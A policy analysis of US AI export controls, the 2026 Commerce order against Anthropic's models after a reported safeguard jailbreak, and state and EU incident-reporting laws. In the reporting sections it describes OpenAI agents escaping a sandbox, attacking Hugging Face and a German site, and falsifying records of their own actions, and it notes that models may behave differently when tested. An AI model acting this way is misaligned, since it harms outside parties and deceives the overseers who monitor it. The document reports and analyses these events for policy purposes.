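Chinese companies have rented a great deal of computing power in foreign data centres. After 2023 they could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently use them lawfully there, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips. A White House adviser said in summer 2026 that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

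Nobody has published a good measurement of how much US cloud compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is about equal to Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. BIS may learn more from licence applications under the November rule, though only from companies that apply.

### The gap in chips and the gap in models

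About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI. These shares count chips by location, so China's share excludes capacity rented abroad. The gap between the two countries' largest data centres is even wider. A Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

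The gap between models is much smaller, at about four to seven months, and UK AISI's hacking tests suggest that it narrowed while the controls were in force. Distillation probably explains part of this, because it needs relatively little computing power.

It doesn't follow from these numbers that the controls caused the gap in chips or failed to widen the gap in models. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, and China has been turning away H200s. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory also hold back Huawei, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the limits on finished chips. Nobody knows how strong Chinese models would be if their developers could buy whatever chips they wanted.

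The licence records suggest that Chinese buyers want far more chips than the controls allow. If smuggled chips were a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million H100-equivalents. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 by the TPP measure, so the 3.4 million chips in the applications would have more than doubled that total. But some buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut their orders. Alibaba sought roughly 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000.

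### Whether the controls buy time

Huang has long argued that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and eventually compete abroad. Some evidence supports him. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that the Chinese government has responded to the controls with targeted investment and a national network for pooling computing power. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that Chinese factories would be able to make enough processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, to supply a large domestic market.

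AI chips need high-bandwidth memory as well as dies, though, and China is short of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted in 2025 that Huawei's chips were also often defective and spread across many developers, which makes it harder to train one very large model.

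China's treatment of the H200 also weakens Huang's argument. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing restricted the imports to help its own chipmakers, so Huawei kept much of its protection from competition. The earlier controls may well have convinced Beijing never to depend on Nvidia again, as Huang's supporters could argue, but in that case selling more chips now would not undo the damage.

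The controls have probably delayed China's AI progress by limiting how many chips Chinese companies can use, but they will probably also lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry later. That drawback looks modest for the next two years because Huawei is so far behind in volume. After that, its size depends largely on whether China learns to make its own memory and chipmaking equipment.

### Compared with testing models

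BIS can control chips without knowing anything about a model. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but nobody can yet measure a model's danger in the same way, and a model, unlike a chip, may detect a test and behave differently. The controls also reach developers that would never volunteer a model for review. CAISI and UK AISI could test Kimi K3, but they had no say over how Moonshot trained it. Limits on chips and rented computing power can affect a company like Moonshot before training starts, even if it later publishes the weights.

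The controls are crude for the same reason. The same chip can train a model that helps design medicines or one that helps break into networks, and the licence papers describe the buyer and the hardware, not what the finished model can do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers identify their customers. A government that relied only on chip controls would have learned about Mythos Preview's hacking skills from press reports.

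Export controls on chips also do not restrain American developers. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, needs no export licence to run chips in the United States. The controls can help domestic safety only indirectly, since fewer chips in China may give American defenders more time to repair their systems before a Chinese open model catches up.

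## Export controls on the models themselves

American developers do not need an export licence to build a model in the United States, and until June 2026 they did not need one to let foreigners use it over the internet. That month the Commerce Department applied export law to two Anthropic models three days after their release. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

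### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who use it to defend software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable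 way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A small number of partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for all foreigners | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of organisations for Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved US organisations |
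| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public | Approved US organisations |

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the 26 June exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

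Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the talks, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction, Fortune (2026) reports. Lutnick addressed the final letter to Brown. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments by Anthropic in the letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks a commitment. The letter does not define a breach or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

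Anthropic said in its announcement that if a new model advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers. It also promised computing power for government research.

After 30 June, Anthropic could legally give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it restored access only to the organisations the government had approved. It said it was coordinating with officials over access for the rest, including its partners abroad. In the second half of July, Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* still described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions.

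### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how Anthropic reacted.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", Rozenshtein reports. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

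Anthropic had given a very different account on the evening the letter arrived. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said it had seen evidence of only one narrow method, which exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. Its fuller account on 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

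More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Their support is some evidence for Anthropic's position, but outsiders cannot check whether the government had evidence beyond the report that Anthropic reviewed. The press also reported that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that claim rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

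The dispute over Anthropic's reaction may partly be about wording. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call, officials gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to repair Fable 5 but not to withdraw it in the meantime. Officials worried about an attack might well have taken that as a refusal.

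*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards the government may have applied. A government can restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's evidence about weaker models is an argument under the first standard. Under the second, the government should also have restricted GPT-5.5, but it did not.

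Officials could still argue that Fable 5 was a special case because of the model behind its filters, Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. A gap in the filters could be alarming even if the first outputs to get through were harmless, because a better attack might release the rest of what the filters block. Lutnick's letter did not include this argument or any other about the technical facts.

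Anthropic's troubled relationship with the administration made the administration's motives harder to judge. In February, the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that this led some people to suspect the government was singling the company out.

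### CAISI's retest

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global reports that he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments.

CAISI does not appear to have published anything about the retest, and the only public description of its findings comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and improved safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane's lawyers repeat this as an independent finding, but they took it from Anthropic's announcement.

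If Anthropic's description is accurate, government testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier. That is awkward for Kessler but not a flat contradiction, because even very good safeguards can have a gap. A published summary could have settled much of this without revealing the technique.

The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users are interrupted more often.

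### The powers behind the letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed letter", a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. BIS has regularly sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about sales to China, and often follows them with public restrictions. The earlier letters dealt with specific buyers or countries, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

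An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published by Mondaq (2026), identifies the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, an export control expert told Reuters.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that BIS enforces, allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get an item.

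The second provision fits the government's worry about hacking, but it does not fit the scope of the order. Barring Canadian programmers from a model does little to keep it from Chinese intelligence unless Chinese agents are likely to use Canadian accounts, and the letter did not say this was likely. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on it.

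Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, set out in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency consultation that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. This explains how BIS handles letters in general, but it doesn't clearly answer whether Commerce followed the Act.

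### Whether using a model is an export

When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and returns text, while the weights stay on the server. Commerce had to treat this exchange as an export, and its past guidance makes that difficult.

Export law covers some transfers of knowledge that never cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Canada. But the regulations require a "release" of technology or source code, and under a 2016 rule, merely potential access to technology is not enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user of Fable 5 receives no such release, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code.

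BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis.

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control. The weights are the easiest to defend as "technology", but controlling them would affect only people who handle them, mostly Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak. The government could also try to control particular outputs, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, as information necessary to develop a controlled item. That might justify banning certain answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the filters could not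 be trusted to block those answers, which was in dispute. The third is access itself. The letter imposed this kind of control, which the old opinions seem to rule out.

Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation could eventually give a foreign company with access to a model much of what the weights would. *Harvard Law Review* answers this by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code, which programmers write, from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation may be easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code, in which case the comparison understates the danger. But the analogy is a good guide to the existing rules, which depend on what a company releases, not on what someone might work out from it.

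The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the controls through an exception for widely disseminated software. This argument looks weaker, because it is hard to claim both that users receive no technology and that the technology has already spread widely.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to fill the gap. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, but it has not become law. BIS had argued for the bill, which suggests that it doubted whether it already had the power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS went ahead anyway with its November rule on rented chips. That rule applies to exported hardware and to changes in its use, but when a foreigner uses Fable 5, there may be no exported item.

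### The control on model weights

An export control written for AI models existed in June 2026, but nobody was enforcing it. The control, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, added the weights of the most advanced models to the export control list and required a licence to send them abroad, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Sources disagree about when the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and *Harvard Law Review* dates the rescission to May 2025. The rescission was only announced that May. Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but the text stayed in the regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) confirms that it was still there in mid-2026. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion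 Rule, including its control on weights, with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

The old control would have been of little use against Fable 5, since customers never received the weights. It was better suited to cases where a company wanted to copy a model to a data centre abroad or an employee tried to take the file to another country. Now that the control has been removed, the export control list has no entry written for model weights, so BIS would probably have to send another letter in such a case. As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category for newly controlled items to publish the technical thresholds that worry it. Every developer would then know whether its models were above them.

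### Customers, allies and the courts

Customers had no warning. Legion, an American legal software company, employs developers in Canada who were using Fable 5 to build its product. It sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Its complaint also relied on a law that protects the free flow of information materials across borders.

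No court ruled on the export order. Legion dropped its case within days of the government lifting the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Anthropic never sued over the order, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the supply-chain designation.

The next company to receive such a letter will have similar reasons to avoid a lawsuit. It would lose customers every day its models were offline, and Anthropic got its models back through negotiation in less time than many courts take to decide a case. A customer who sues has much less to gain from continuing the lawsuit once the government lifts the restriction. BIS could therefore use the power repeatedly without a judge ever deciding whether it exists.

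At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that an American power to switch off AI models would hurt both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it. A Congressional Research Service report of 31 July, summarised by MeriTalk (2026), found that the shutdown had renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American models.

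Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative, and an American export order cannot cut off access to them. Anthropic's tests had already shown that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what alarmed officials about Fable 5. A control on access works only while the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer is subject to American law. Using such controls often would push foreign customers towards models that the controls don't cover.

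### How OpenAI's launch changed

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, the same day Commerce partly relented on Mythos 5. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and it told them which partners were taking part.

OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and said it was the best route to a wider release while the company helped the administration develop a "repeatable process". It also described the government's reviews as unsustainable, according to Axios. The go-ahead for a broad launch became public on 8 July, so the request delayed OpenAI by about 12 days. Because the agencies had not yet finished the framework that the June order called for, OpenAI had to satisfy officials who had no settled procedure.

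OpenAI has not said that it complied out of fear of an export order. It may have wanted good relations with a government that was about to write the rules, or it may have shared the security concerns. But Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI made its decision, and OpenAI almost certainly took that into account.

In testimony in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, presented the agency's power to restrict models as a reason for developers to take part in the voluntary review in the June order. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers ignore the review process, and that the industry is now aware of this, S&P Global reports.

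### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress says that it does, and several law firms come close to agreeing. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the review voluntary on its face but warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it very risky to decline. Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

The June order's clause against mandatory licensing does not settle the matter, because Lutnick's letter relied on a different law. A developer can still lawfully release a model in the United States without showing it to anyone, which a true approval system would prohibit.

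Officials defend the letter as an exception. Sacks described it as a last resort against a company that would not act, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and said he expected further rules on model releases to build on the June order. Commerce lifted the restriction after 18 days, which gives this defence some support, because a government that simply wanted control over releases could have kept the licence requirement. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

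That defence is harder to reconcile with what happened before the letter. Anthropic had given the government early access to Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials approved its release. Fox Business's sources add that the government had told Anthropic this would be the first test case for the June order. If these accounts are right, Anthropic followed the voluntary process and lost its product three days later. Other developers can conclude that they need to keep officials satisfied after release as well, but nobody has published what that takes.

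For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the licence requirement was backed by criminal penalties, though it applied only to foreigners. For GPT-5.6, the government only made a request. Any developer with many customers abroad is in an intermediate position, because it may release a model without consent, but the government can take away its foreign market the same evening. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes the pressure on such a company but not the procedure, since an ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they must prove and gives them something to rely on once they have. The phrase also doesn't fit a small company with only American customers, which an export order would barely affect.

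The threat may change as developers learn to identify their users' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that during the shutdown, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can check nationality reliably, it could respond to another letter by blocking only foreign nationals. The order would then do less damage in the United States, which might also make officials more willing to issue one.

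## Mandatory reporting

An export order can take a model off the market in one evening, but officials must first learn that something is wrong. Reporting laws are meant to make developers tell them. Each law must specify which developers it covers, what they must disclose, to whom and how quickly, and how much of that information the public may see.

### The federal duty of 2023

The first American reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, how they protected model weights from theft,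 and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order applied earlier in a model's development than current state laws do, because companies had to report a training run before there was a model to test. Congress has not replaced the order, so the reporting duties now in force come from individual states and the European Union.

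### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

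A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages the dangers of internal use. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The company, not the state, writes the standards. It reviews them at least once a year and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

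A company that breaks its published framework violates the law. This gives its promises some force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Competition could explain these changes as well as the law could.

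A large developer must also publish a report on each new model, summarizing its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The report may appear on the day of release, so people outside the company may have no time to object beforehand. The company can black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

Developers send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must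 also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under this law for hiding them.

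SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, as long as they reasonably believe this. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

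The protection does not cover an engineer who works on something else and sees a danger that breaks no law. It also does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed late in the bill's passage. A California Assembly analysis lists other late concessions. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took the internal-use assessments out of the public disclosures. They also limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, which mattered a great deal in July 2026.

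### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the amendments aligned the act's computing and revenue thresholds, and some key definitions, with those in California's law. Older summaries that describe compulsory annual audits and a threshold based on spending are out of date.

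The largest difference is speed. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the period begins when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe, so it can't postpone its report until a long internal investigation is over. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must separately warn a public authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also file quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use.

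The reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened a portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so only the state can enforce it. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

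A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems itself and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also begins in 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 315 adds an independent audit of whether a developer complies, which the other two states lack.

### The European Union

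The EU's AI Act covers less powerful models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, give it to the AI Office on request, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A code of practice turns that phrase into days. Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published in July 2025, and a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The time limit for a first report depends on the harm:

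- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

While the incident continues, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. Signatories also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks around the time of its release. For their most capable models on the market, they update this report at least every six months. California and New York receive only summaries of the corresponding assessments.

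| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Regular filings | Internal-use summary every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Internal-use summary every 3 months | Updated model report at least every 6 months |
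| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's rules apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. The American state laws address unreleased models more explicitly, but they define incidents narrowly.

### California's first year

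The first serious test of California's SB 53 was OpenAI's July incident, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its own models had done it. The law played no part in either announcement. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

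The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

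Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three do not apply. By the same reasoning, a foreign spy agency could steal the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was injured. The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that causes only property loss.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applied. The clause excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. METR later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report, at least once it knew about the falsified records. It would be harder to show a materially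 higher catastrophic risk, which the clause also requires and the statute does not explain how to measure. The company makes the first judgment, and it has little reason to conclude that it must report.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, KQED reports, but OpenAI chose what to tell them. According to Mission Local, the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an incident that month in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it.

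The state learned more through the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has the power to issue subpoenas. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. If the figure of 80 is right, even the subpoenas produced little more than a count. The complaint's heading cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

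Outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports California has received. The reporting portal's page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no count, and the first official summary is not due until 2027. That summary will be anonymised and aggregated, and it may contain little information, because so few companies are above the threshold that almost any useful detail could identify one of them. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

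### Plans to widen the duty

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. The company had opposed SB 1047, the tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the July attack.

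In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the resulting recommendations, released in November, would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, widen the range of reportable incidents and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. All these changes need legislation, and lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December.

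Changing the definition of a reportable incident would achieve more than shortening the deadline. Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report within 48 hours in July, the state would have received nothing, because officials did not consider the attack reportable. New York may have the same problem because its lawmakers borrowed heavily from California's definitions, although its reports will arrive much sooner.

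### The federal effort to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, it directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order created a litigation task force at the Justice Department and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with burdensome rules. It also specifically targeted reporting laws, telling officials to look for state laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment and asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace conflicting state ones.

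An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that an order lacks the force of an act of Congress, and that the government would have to persuade a court that a particular law is unconstitutional. The task force is expected to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce and free speech. American courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, so the free-speech argument looks weak against a duty to state when an accident happened. It might be stronger against a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk.

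The order has not stopped the states so far. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order was issued, California's law took effect on schedule, and Illinois followed with its own law. Congress could override all three, but the main bills now before it would leave stricter state laws in place.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document in place of its own reporting requirements, provided the federal reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer might use that clause to withhold information from California if its testing agreement with CAISI counts as a contract and requires secrecy, though nobody seems to have tried.

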